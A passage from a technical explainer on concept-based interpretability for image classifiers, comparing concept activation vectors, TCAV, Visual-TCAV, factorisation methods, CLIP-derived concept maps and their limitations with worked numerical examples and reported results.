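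$$M(x,y) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x,y) > T_k]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights until the map agrees as well as possible with the labelled pixels. Suppose a dog fills three cells of the two-channel example, with its head in the top left, where $A_1$ is active, and its body in the bottom row, where $A_2$ is active. With any threshold between 0 and 2, the IoU with the dog is 1/3 for $A_1$ alone and 2/3 for $A_2$ alone. Combining the channels covers all three cells, for an IoU of 1.

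Net2Vec found that most concepts needed several channels and that one channel often helped represent several concepts. Some improvement over the best single channel was inevitable, since a combination can always give the other channels a weight of zero. But if each concept had its own channel, adding the others would hardly have helped.

Net2Vec needs someone to outline each new concept in many images. These detailed labels also make its maps harder to interpret, because training can find any combination of channels that separates the labelled pixels from the rest, even if later layers don't combine the channels in a similar way.

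### Learning a direction from example images

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), which needs only a set of images that show the concept and a set of random images. Collecting these is much easier than outlining the concept in each image. They record one layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier on them to tell the two sets apart. The CAV is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the images with the concept.

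Some of their experiments used only 30 images per concept, collected with a search engine. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes or training labels, and the network stays unchanged.

The concept vector also depends on the choice of negative examples. For related textures, Kim and colleagues used the other textures as negatives, such as dotted and meshed patterns for "striped". The "striped" vector then points towards what distinguishes stripes from dots and meshes. A vector learned against random photographs might point partly towards features that all close-ups of textures share.

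A linear classifier produces a vector for any two sets of pictures, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its effect on the class score, measured by the TCAV score, is consistent. To check what a vector had captured, they sorted pictures by the cosine similarity between each picture's activations and the vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes.

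Sorting requires one number per picture, which a CAV from a convolutional layer provides. Kim and colleagues flatten the layer first, so a layer with 14 × 14 cells and 1,024 channels becomes a list of 200,704 values. The CAV has an entry for each value, so there is no single 1,024-entry vector to project each position onto.

We could still cut the CAV into 196 pieces, one per cell, and multiply each by the activations at the same cell. This would divide the score among positions, but the weights would depend on where the concept appeared in the examples. Suppose a layer has one channel and two cells, and the striped object is always on the left in the examples. The examples give activations of (2, 0) and the random images give (0, 0), so the CAV, taken as the difference between the averages, is (2, 0). If a new picture has stripes on the right, its activations are (0, 2). The products are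 then 0 in both cells, so the map is blank even though the channel responded to the stripes.

### From a CAV to a map

Concept localisation maps, introduced in 2020, take the dot product of the unmodified CAV with the whole layer's activations and treat this concept score as a new output. We can then apply standard attribution methods to it instead of to a class score. One version computes the concept score's gradient with respect to the pixels, and another covers parts of the image and measures how much the score falls.

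These maps show which pixels affected the concept's score, so they aren't projections as defined by the formula above. They avoid the mistake of treating each cell as a patch of pixels, but they have the weaknesses of the methods they borrow. In the example with stripes on the right, both versions would still fail, because that side doesn't affect the score.

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) removes the dependence on position by averaging the CAV over all cells, which leaves one number $p_k$ per channel. In the small example, the average of (2, 0) is 1, and multiplying the new picture's activations by 1 gives (0, 2), with the stripes in the right place. *Visual-TCAV* computes the CAV by subtracting the average activations of the negative images from those of the concept images, because earlier work had found this more consistent than training a classifier.

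Averaging over cells and averaging over images can happen in either order, so the pooled vector is also the difference between the two sets' pooled activations:

$$p_k = \bar F_k^{\,\text{concept}} - \bar F_k^{\,\text{negative}}.$$

The method is therefore very close to the SVM detectors of Zhou and colleagues, but it uses a difference of averages instead of an SVM. The map is $M = \text{ReLU}\big(\sum_k p_k A_k\big)$, where the ReLU sets the map to zero wherever the activations have a negative projection onto the concept vector.

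The step that differs most from CAM is the normalisation. Instead of stretching each map to its own range, De Santis and colleagues fix the range for each concept using the example images. They summarise each example's map by its contraharmonic mean, the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values, which stays close to the high values in the map. For a map with the values 4, 0, 1 and 1, it is 18/6 = 3, whereas the ordinary mean is 1.5. The median over the concept images becomes the upper limit $u$, and the median over the negative images becomes the lower limit $\ell$:

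$$\hat M(x,y) = \frac{\min\big(\max(M(x,y),\, \ell),\, u\big) - \ell}{u - \ell}.$$

If $\ell$ is 1 and $u$ is 3, a cell with the value 2 gets 0.5, and any cell below 1 gets 0. So a picture without the concept should produce a mostly dark map, and we can compare the brightness of maps across pictures.

The map can come from any convolutional layer, but the choice involves a trade-off between detail and detection. De Santis and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers outlined church pews more finely but didn't detect cars well. They estimate the concept's effect on the output separately, by multiplying the map by integrated gradients computed from the layer's activations.

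To test the method, they trained networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and varied the share of training images that had a tag. Each tag was a coloured square at a random place in the image, containing a letter specific to the class. In the published examples, the maps for a network trained without tags marked the objects but not the tags. When half of the training images had tags, the maps marked both. When all of them did, the maps marked the "T" for taxis and the "C" for cucumbers but mostly did not mark the objects.

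The concept maps therefore changed with what the network had learned, even though the tags were visible in the test pictures. The exception was the zebras' "Z", to which the method gave an attribution of nearly zero even for the network trained on fully tagged images. That network called any picture without a "T" or a "C" a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". A map that highlights places in the picture could not show this rule properly, because the evidence for "zebra" was the absence of the other two tags.

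### Factorising the activations

Learning a vector from examples requires someone to think of the concept first. Deep Feature Factorization, a method from 2018, finds directions in the activations themselves. It takes the activation vectors at every position in a set of images and stacks them into a table $\bar A$, with one row per position and one column per channel. It then looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to the original:

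$$\bar A \approx U W^\top.$$

This is non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Each column of $W$ is a direction in activation space, and the matching column of $U$ gives the amount of that direction at each position. Arranging each column of $U$ back into the grid gives a map for every image, so the factorisation produces both the directions and the maps.

To see how this differs from a plain projection, suppose a layer has two channels and four positions, and the factorisation finds the directions $w_1 = (2, 1)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$.

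| Activations at the position | Amount of $w_1$ | Amount of $w_2$ | Dot product with $w_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 4) | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activations (0, 3) consist entirely of $w_2$, but their dot product with $w_1$ is 3 because the two directions overlap in the second channel. Projection onto $w_1$ would therefore colour this location even though $w_1$ isn't needed to explain its activations. Factorisation corrects for the overlap. If we allow negative amounts, the best amounts are $U = \bar A W (W^\top W)^{-1}$, where $\bar A W$ contains the dot products and $(W^\top W)^{-1}$ removes what the directions share.

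Without negative numbers, patterns can only add up, not cancel, which tends to produce recognisable parts. But the factorisation still isn't unique. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce the same table exactly, and their maps are the original feature maps. The researcher also chooses the number of directions. A factorisation is one way of describing the activations, and a good fit doesn't prove that the network represents the patterns as separate concepts.

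CRAFT, from 2022, applies the same idea to one class at a time. It cuts images of the class into crops, runs them through the network and factorises the pooled activations into directions and the amount of each direction in each crop. For a new image, it keeps the directions fixed and calculates only the amounts. It also estimates how important each direction is by varying these amounts and measuring how the class score changes. To name a direction, a person still has to look at the crops that contain the most of it.

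A sparse autoencoder looks for many more directions, often more than the layer has channels, but allows only a few of them to be active at any position. It is a small extra network, trained to reproduce the activations from the amounts

$$z(x,y) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e\, a(x,y) + b\big), \qquad a(x,y) \approx W_d\, z(x,y) + b',$$

with a penalty or a fixed limit on the number of non-zero entries in $z$. Each row of $W_e$ is a vector to project onto, and the corresponding entry of $z$ at every position is its map. The constant $b$ acts as a threshold, so the map can be exactly zero wherever the dot product is too small. Each column of $W_d$ gives the direction that the entry adds back, which needn't be the same as the one used for the projection.

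On a vision transformer, researchers can apply this to the patch tokens, although attention will already have mixed them. De Santis and colleagues consider the results on images promising, but note that sparse autoencoders often fail to extract the concept a researcher wants, even when it matters for the task. Someone who wants a map of "lipstick" may therefore have to use examples instead.

### Directions from text

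CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, can provide $v$ without examples. It turns images and text into vectors in the same space and places each picture's vector close to its caption's vector. The vector for the phrase "has feathers" can then be used as a concept vector for images. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors of the class names.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) starts from such text vectors for thousands of phrases. It adjusts them slightly so that the concept scores reproduce CLIP's predictions, with a penalty that keeps each vector close to its original text vector. Projecting the features of each image patch onto an adjusted vector gives a map for that phrase.

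The adjustment can weaken the connection between a vector and its name. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave 100 times more weight to reproducing the predictions, combined accuracy on familiar and new classes rose from 0.682 to 0.692, but unrelated concepts appeared among the strongest concepts. Even with the standard setting, the concepts listed for a picture of the sea included a hammock that wasn't there. The list is made by multiplying the picture's concept scores by those of the class name, so it can include things people associate with the sea.

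They measured the maps on photographs of one bird species, the indigo bunting. For "a blue-gray body", the brightest point lay on the bird in 96.7% of the images, compared with 1.7% for "a red face", which the species doesn't have. The top 10% of the map had an IoU with the bird's outline of 0.42 for the blue-gray body and 0.02 for the red face. The maps therefore distinguished a concept that was present from one that was absent. But the outline covered the whole bird, so a map of "bird" would have passed the same test. With only one class and two phrases, the test can't show whether the method separates a body from a wing.

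### ConEx: vectors from segments

We can use CLIP's text vectors to explain CLIP, but to explain another network we need vectors in that network's own activation space. Language can still help us collect the examples for those vectors. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list the visible attributes of a class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. GroundedSAM, a segmentation system, then outlines each attribute in images of the class. The method keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the images and overlap sufficiently with the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

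The vector is the difference between the average activations of 100 segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. Elisha and colleagues use segments because whole pictures of floppy ears also contain grass and people, and a vector made from them points partly towards those. They pass the segment's outline through the network along with the picture, and at every layer they keep only the activations from inside it. This avoids the artificial edges that filling the rest of the picture with black would create. The rest of the method resembles Visual-TCAV. They pool the vector over positions, project the activations onto it and set negative values to zero. They then divide by the largest value that the average concept segment produces.

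On held-out segments, the average cosine similarity between the activations and the concept vector was 0.68 for vectors made from segments and 0.59 for vectors made from whole images. This comparison somewhat favours the segment vectors, because the test examples were also segments. On a ResNet-50, using 10 segments per concept instead of 100 lowered the similarity from 0.69 to 0.55, while using 50 gave nearly the same similarity as 100.

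To explain a class, ConEx multiplies each concept map by a map from layer-wise relevance propagation, weights each product by how far the class probability falls when the concept's region is blacked out, and adds up the results. Elisha and colleagues tested these combined maps by inserting and deleting pixels in order of importance. The table gives the areas under the resulting curves for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, multiplied by 100. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

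| Map | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 12.68 |
| Grad-CAM inside ConEx, in place of relevance propagation | 58.68 | 8.92 |
| ConEx with Visual-TCAV's vectors | 56.98 | 10.61 |
| ConEx | 59.21 | 8.34 |

The difference between the last two rows is good evidence that the segment vectors help, because nothing else changed. The improvement over plain Grad-CAM is harder to interpret, because ConEx chooses its weights by blacking out regions and measuring the fall in probability, which is much the same as what the deletion test measures. None of these figures tests an individual concept map.

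The combined maps also matched the outlines of objects well, with a mean IoU of 0.76 compared with 0.58 for Grad-CAM. Some of that match comes from selecting only concepts that overlap with the object. Railway tracks lie outside the train, so they would probably be excluded, and the combined map could hardly show that a network relied on them. ConEx makes no maps for vision transformers. Elisha and colleagues build concept vectors for these models but consider locating concepts in mixed patch tokens an unsolved problem.

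### LAD: factorisation with names

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses language to name the directions of a factorisation. Ordinary NMF learns both the amounts $U$ and the directions $W$. The paper's method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), fixes $U$ in advance and learns only $W$.

A language model proposes 25 concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. For each cell of a grid, usually 7 × 7, LAD draws a thin red circle on the picture at that place and has CLIP compare the marked picture with the phrase. The circle draws CLIP's response towards that spot, so the similarities form a rough map of the concept. Putting all these maps into a table $S$, LAD then finds the non-negative $W$ that minimises

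$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \bar A - S W^\top \rVert^2,$$

where $\bar A$ again contains the activations of the network under study. Each column of $W$ now has a name. For a new picture, LAD no longer needs CLIP. It keeps $W$ fixed and calculates the amounts that best reproduce the network's activations, and these amounts form the final maps.

Akash and colleagues compared LAD with CRAFT, ICE and FACE, which are all based on NMF. FACE also requires the reconstructed activations to lead to the same predictions as the original ones. The researchers measured how well adding the most important concepts restored the network's predictions and how much removing them damaged the predictions, so higher scores are better in both columns. The figures are for a ResNet-34 and 500 ImageNet classes.

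| Method | Adding concepts | Removing concepts |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| LAD with learned amounts in place of CLIP's | 0.942 | 0.507 |

The last row shows ordinary NMF on the same activations. It preserved the network's predictions just as well when nothing was removed, but removing its most important directions did far less damage. A factorisation can therefore reproduce the activations well enough without isolating the directions that the prediction depends on. Akash and colleagues conclude that language leads to better directions. It can, but FACE scored higher on removal without using language. On retinal photographs, however, LAD had the best removal score, 0.954 compared with 0.863 for FACE.

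These scores test whether the directions matter to the prediction, not whether their names are right. In the published examples, the names fit well. "Maple neck" marks the neck of every electric guitar, while FACE's leading direction marks a different part each time. But CLIP's maps constrain only the training step. If CLIP responded to the whole guitar when prompted for its neck, LAD would learn a direction for guitars and label it "maple neck", and removing that direction would still damage the prediction. Checking the name requires outlines of the necks, or pictures of guitars without necks.

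## How does a concept map compare with a class activation map?

A concept map and a class activation map are both weighted sums of the same feature maps. However, a concept map shows where a concept is present in an image, while a class activation map shows which regions the network uses to predict a class, so the two can differ completely for the same image.

### One picture, two maps

Suppose that in the two-channel example, the first channel responds to cows and the second to grass. The picture shows a cow in the top left and grass along the bottom. The concept vector for "grass" is $v = (0, 1)$, so the concept map is just the second feature map:

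$$M_v = 0 \cdot A_1 + 1 \cdot A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{bmatrix}.$$

If the network's weights for the class "cow" are (1, 0.5), grass counts as evidence for a cow. If they are (1, 0), it doesn't. The class activation maps for these two networks are

$$M_{(1,\,0.5)} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M_{(1,\,0)} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

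The concept map is the same for both networks, because the grass is still in the picture and the layer still responds to it.

The class map shows that the bottom row added to the cow score in the first network, but not whether that row contained grass, mud or the cow's legs. A viewer who says "grass" is relying on the photograph. Zooming in doesn't always help. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a golf ball, whose dimples and round shape occupy the same place, so no map of locations can show which of them the network recognised.

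| | Class activation map | Concept map |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a bright cell | The position raised the class score | The layer responds to the concept there |
| Extra examples | None | Usually dozens of images with the concept, and others without it |
| Resolution | The grid of the last convolutional layer | The grid of any layer, though early layers may not detect complex concepts |
| Changes with the class | Yes | No |
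| Cost per picture | One forward pass, plus one backward pass for Grad-CAM | One forward pass, once the vector exists |
| Direct test | Alter the picture and measure the class score | Compare the map with labelled regions, and with pictures that lack the concept |

A concept map may not need many extra examples. De Santis and colleagues started with 120 images of "striped" and 75 of "steeple", then repeated their analysis with only 30 of each. Their estimate of the concept's effect on the class changed by less than 0.01 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 30 random images to the 30 examples also made little difference. However, they tested only these two concepts on one network.

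Visual-TCAV's fixed brightness range makes a large difference on pictures without the concept. De Santis and colleagues made concept maps for a tag with the letter "C", using pictures that didn't contain the tag. The maps' average brightness was 0.44 when they stretched each map to its own range, but 0.003 when they used the range fixed from the concept's examples. On pictures with the tag, the two versions matched its position about equally well, so the fault in stretching each map separately would be easy to miss in a test that included only such pictures.

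### Measuring use across a class

To find out whether a network uses a concept, we need to connect the concept vector to an output. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the method for which Kim and colleagues introduced these vectors, does this with a directional derivative. Let $a$ be all the activations of a layer for picture $x$, and let $h_c$ be the rest of the network, which computes the score for class $c$ from them. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is

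$$S_{v,c}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_c(a + \varepsilon v) - h_c(a)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_c(a) \cdot v.$$

Sensitivity is how fast the class score would rise if we added a little of the concept to the activations. In the example, adding ε of the grass pattern at every position raises the mean of $A_2$ by ε. The cow score then rises by 0.5ε in the first network and not at all in the second, so the sensitivity is 0.5 in the first and 0 in the second. Both values would be the same for a picture with no grass, so sensitivity doesn't measure how much the grass in this picture contributed to the cow score.

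The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which the sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}_{v,c} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S_{v,c}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|},$$

where $X_c$ is the set of pictures of class $c$. If adding stripes would raise the zebra score for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the score is 0.8. On two widely used networks, Kim and colleagues found that "red" was important for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. They also found that "female" was highly relevant to aprons, although none of these concepts were among the networks' labels.

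The score depends only on the signs of the derivatives, not their sizes, so a network with a weight of 0.001 for grass would get the same score as one with a weight of 0.5. If only global average pooling and a linear layer follow the layer being tested, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the score for any one vector can only be 0 or 1.

Kim and colleagues check whether a concept's score is consistent across their repeated training runs by using a two-sided t-test, corrected for multiple tests, of whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the concept's scores with those of vectors trained on random images. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the vectors failed the significance test. Passing the test shows that the effect is consistent, but not that it is large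 or that the vector represents the labelled concept.

Two similar experiments led to different conclusions about the TCAV score. In one, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned pictures, varying how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do worse. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. For cucumbers, for example, the score for the object itself and the accuracy without captions both rose as the training captions became less reliable.

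De Santis and colleagues tested the networks from their coloured-tag experiment on wrongly tagged pictures, such as taxis with the zebra's "Z". TCAV gave the right answer for the network trained without tags. For the others, it gave high scores to both the objects and the tags, even where the drop in accuracy showed that one mattered much more. We would expect this, because TCAV ignores the size of a concept's effect. The score can help show whether a class is sensitive to a concept, but it is a poor way to rank concepts that both have an effect.

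### Joining presence and use

Visual-TCAV adds the missing size and applies to a single picture. De Santis and colleagues first compute integrated gradients at the chosen layer, with feature maps of zero as the baseline. They keep only the positive values and scale them so that their total is 1 for the class whose score rose most above the baseline, and proportionally less for other classes. The concept attribution is then

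$$\sum_{x,y} \hat M(x,y) \sum_k \hat p_k\, \hat I_k(x,y),$$

where $\hat I_k$ contains the scaled gradients for channel $k$ and $\hat M$ is the normalised concept map. The channel weights $\hat p_k$ come from the pooled concept vector, with negative entries set to zero and the largest set to 1.

In the first cow network, the integrated gradients are 1 in the top left and 0.25 in each bottom cell. If "cow" has the highest score, these become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The grass vector selects the second channel and the concept map selects the bottom row, so the attribution of grass is 1/3, which is its share of the score. In the second network, the attribution of grass is 0, although the concept map is the same.

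Attributions for different classes are harder to compare. For example, a class with the weights −0.5 and 1 has a score of 0.5 and a scaled total of 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. Grass is the only positive evidence, so it again gets 1/3. But grass added 1 to this class's score and only 0.5 to the cow's. The attributions don't show this difference because the method discards the negative evidence from the first channel and then shrinks what remains.

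The method can explain mistakes, while a class map only shows the image regions behind them. When a ResNet-50 classified a picture of an ox as a dalmatian, De Santis and colleagues attributed more than half of the dalmatian score to "spotted". For a picture of a golf ball, grass had a small but positive attribution, while Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted mainly the ball.

The attributions were tested on large networks by gradually removing the part of the activations along each concept vector and measuring the class score. On the ResNet-50, the average score during removal was 14.2 for the concepts with the highest attribution in their class, 18.4 for those in second place and 18.9 for those in third. The scores matched the attribution order less well on InceptionV3. With at most three concepts per class, a perfect order isn't hard to achieve. The test also can't show whether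 a vector represents the concept it is named after, because the same vector defines what to remove.

De Santis and colleagues also compared Visual-TCAV with Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, using 60 pictures and two networks for which they knew whether the object or the tag mattered more. They gave each explanation to the language model GPT-5 and had it judge which mattered more. It was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 72% with Grad-CAM and 66% with integrated gradients. However, the Visual-TCAV explanations included a numerical attribution for each concept, which nearly answers the question. The comparison also didn't include human participants.

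All this takes longer to compute than a class activation map. Explaining one picture at seven layers took one to two minutes on a desktop computer with a graphics card, using 300 steps for integrated gradients. Using 20 steps instead gave almost identical attributions and cut the time for a set of 200 pictures on InceptionV3 from about 24 minutes to three and a half.

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2022, produces a finer map. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to pass the class score down through the network, but at a chosen layer it keeps the relevance of only one or a few channels and sets the rest to zero before continuing to the pixels. In the first cow network, keeping only the second channel leaves a relevance of 0.25 in each bottom cell, and the method passes these values down to show which pixels caused them. In the second network,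 no relevance remains to pass down. The map shows where a pattern is and how much it contributed to the class score. But the method normally treats channels as concepts, so a person still has to work out what each channel responds to.

### Vectors that separate the examples but point elsewhere

These hybrids are limited by the quality of their concept vectors. Training a linear classifier gives a direction that separates the examples, which may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. *Navigating Neural Space*, a 2025 paper by Pahde and colleagues, calls this directional divergence.

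For example, suppose the first channel in a layer responds to both the concept and brightness, and the second responds only to brightness.

| Position | Activations | Projection onto (1, −1) | Projection onto (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, no concept | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Bright, no concept | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 |
| Dark, concept | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Bright, concept | (3, 2) | 1 | 3 |

A good classifier will find the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the brightness and separates the examples perfectly. But adding the concept moves the activations along (1, 0). Suppose the class score is the first channel plus twice the second. Adding the concept then raises the score by 1, but the directional derivative along (1, −1) is 1 − 2 = −1, so TCAV would show the concept counting against the class.

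The difference between the average activations with and without the concept is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), the correct direction. De Santis and colleagues compute their vectors this way and note that the method is mathematically equivalent to that of Pahde and colleagues. But (1, −1) makes a better map here. It gives 1 wherever the concept is present, whereas (1, 0) gives a bright place without the concept a higher value than a dark place with it. So locating a concept and estimating its effect may require two different vectors, but Visual-TCAV uses the same one for both.

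### Concepts without a single direction

A single vector cannot represent every concept. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer has to separate these four classes linearly, but its training does not require it to separate the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the others in the same way.

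Suppose the average activations are (1, 1) for tigers, (3, 3) for zebras, (1, 3) for lions and (3, 1) for cows. Each class is at one corner of a square, so a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. But the activations of the two striped animals add up to (4, 4), and so do those of the two plain ones. Their projections onto any vector $v$ therefore have the same total for both pairs, so tigers and zebras can't both score higher than lions and cows.

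Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the vector with a region of activation space, which can consist of several separate clusters. They train a support vector classifier with a kernel, a function that measures how close two sets of activations are, so the boundary can curve around each cluster. In place of the TCAV score, they use the share of a class's pictures that fall inside the region. To get a map for the concept, they subtract a picture's closeness to the negative examples from its closeness to the positive ones and apply a standard attribution method to the difference.

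The region solves the problem with the four animals, but this score measures whether a concept is present, not whether the network uses it to identify the class. If most cow pictures contain grass and the layer detects it, most of them will fall inside the region for "grass", even if grass has zero weight for the class "cow".

A vector's accuracy on new examples gives some indication of whether a straight boundary is good enough. Accuracy on the training examples is a poor guide, because a layer with 200,704 values can nearly always separate a few dozen pictures. For "striped" on a ResNet-50, Nicolson and colleagues report accuracy above 96% in every layer they tested. For medical concepts in a network that detects melanoma, accuracy was only 50–65% with random images as negatives. Either the concepts have no single direction or the network hasn't learned them well, and we can't tell which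 from the accuracy alone.

### Entangled concepts

A concept vector can also separate its examples well and still represent more than its label. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a set of artificial images of shapes whose colour, texture and position they could control. They trained one network on images where all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely, and another on images where every red object was a triangle. In the second network, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in somewhat similar directions. In a third network, trained on images where every red object was a triangle and every triangle was red, the two vectors were almost as similar as two versions of the same vector.

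Vectors for concepts that can't occur together tended to point in opposing directions, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

Entanglement can make a concept seem important when the class doesn't depend on it. For the class "striped triangles", "red" had a high TCAV score in the second network but not in the first. The second network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use the colour. It could still have used it, because red was a reliable sign of a triangle in the training images, and a network can use an extra clue without making mistakes. Changing the colour of the shapes and measuring the class score would test this more directly.

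For the melanoma network, using images labelled as lacking a feature as negative examples, instead of random images, raised the accuracy of the medical vectors to 60–75%. Vectors for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which are unrelated to the disease, reached 80–90%. But a vector that separates irregular streaks from no streaks may point towards streaks of any kind. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that entanglement made the TCAV results for this task uninterpretable. They recommend checking whether related vectors have the expected similarities before interpreting any scores. For example, the vectors for regular and irregular streaks should point in different directions.

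### Layers and positions that disagree

A concept has a separate vector in every layer, and these vectors needn't have the same effect. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding the first in an earlier layer produces the same activations in the later layer as adding the second there. A single ReLU between the layers is enough to make the vectors inconsistent. If we add 1 before the ReLU, an activation of 2 becomes 3 and the output rises by 1, but an activation of −1 becomes 0 and the output doesn't change. No fixed amount added after the ReLU can match both cases.

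For smooth functions, concept vectors can provably be consistent between layers only if the layers in between combine a linear function with one that repeats whenever the input shifts by the concept vector, which is unlikely in a real network. In a ResNet-50, the ordinary vectors for "striped" were more consistent than random ones, but even vectors optimised for consistency weren't fully consistent.

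Conclusions about classes can depend on which layer is tested. "Striped" appeared to raise the scores for tigers and leopards in the penultimate layer tested, but not in earlier layers, though all of them encoded stripes well. Nicolson and colleagues measured such conflicts with a score that is 1 if a concept's effect has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers split evenly. If three of four layers agree, the score is 0.5. The average on ImageNet was 0.87, and 14% of the combinations of concept and class scored 0.5 or less. They recommend testing several layers.

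He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, try to remove the conflict by merging the vectors. They compress each layer's vector to a common length, train a small network to bring vectors for the same concept closer together, and combine them into one global vector, which they convert back into a vector for each layer. For "dotted" and the class "zebra" on GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the TCAV scores across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019.

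This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training directly penalises differences between the layers' TCAV scores, and some of those differences may be real. The merged vectors can also make it harder to tell concepts apart. For the class "honeycomb" on MobileNetV2, merging lowered the average score for "honeycombed" from 0.572 to 0.511 and raised the average score for "stratified" from 0.474 to 0.508. He and colleagues also report that concept maps made with their vectors follow the zebra more closely and include less sky, but they support this only with example pictures.

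Merging the vectors did offer some protection against manipulation. When He and colleagues altered the example images for "dotted" to make the concept seem important for zebras, its score in the targeted layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96 with ordinary vectors, but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with merged ones.

A concept vector from a flattened layer can also depend on position. Nicolson and colleagues show this by calculating the length of the part of the vector that belongs to each cell. When all the examples had stripes on the left, these lengths were large on the left and close to zero on the right. This dependence can be useful, but pooling removes it. For example, one network had to recognise striped triangles only on the left. "Stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score for this class, while "stripes on the right" often didn't differ significantly from random vectors.

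### Do concepts activate in the right place?

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested concept maps on the CUB bird photographs, which come with labels for 112 concepts, such as "white throat", and the locations of the centres of 12 body parts. They used a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which projects a trained network's pooled activations onto concept vectors and predicts the class from those projections alone.

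In such a model, presence and use fit together exactly. If $\theta_j$ is the weight of concept $j$ for a class, the class activation map is the weighted sum of the concept maps:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_j \theta_j\, M_{v_j}(x,y).$$

The first cow network's map, for example, is the map for the vector (1, 0) plus half the map for grass. So we can calculate how much each concept added at each position, provided the vectors represent the concepts they are named after.

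Aysel and colleagues found that the bird had the concept that contributed most to the prediction in only 49% of the pictures. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was "white throat". This test may be too strict, because a contribution is the product of a weight and a projection, and is positive when both are negative. The absence of a white throat can therefore be good evidence for a redstart. When the researchers ranked concepts by their projections alone, the top concept was present in 84% of the pictures.

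The maps did much worse on location. Aysel and colleagues marked the brightest part of each map and checked whether it contained the centre of the right body part. The table gives the results for the top concept in each picture, along with the share of centres that a randomly placed region of the same size would contain on average.

| Share of the image marked | Ranked by contribution | Ranked by projection | Random region |
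|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 39.2% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 54.5% | 50% |

These results are only slightly better than chance, and a region in the middle of the picture might do better, since the bird is usually there. Absent concepts can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the results are similar when we rank concepts by projection, where most of the top concepts are present. The test does penalise a map that covers part of a wing but misses its centre, though that can hardly explain errors such as a map for "blue crown" that highlighted the area around the leg.

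Aysel and colleagues attribute the problem partly to natural correlations between concepts. Birds with grey legs also share other features, and the example images show the whole bird, so the classifier can tell them from other birds without finding the legs. In one picture of a nuthatch, the map for "grey leg" covered the entire body. Making vectors from outlined segments, as ConEx does, addresses this cause directly, but someone would have to run the same test on those vectors to see how much it helps.

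## Do the maps help people find out what a network relies on?

An accurate map is only useful if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion about the network. Researchers test this by showing people maps and asking them questions whose answers the researchers already know. In these tests, people can often tell which object a map depicts, but they are much worse at noticing a fault that nobody has told them to look for.

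### Naming the object and rating the network

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies of Grad-CAM with online workers. In the first, workers chose which of two objects a map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would be right half the time, so guided backpropagation was no help and Guided Grad-CAM helped modestly. The study didn't test whether workers could tell what the network had used to recognise the object, so a map that covered a cat would do well even if the network had relied on a sofa to recognise the cat.

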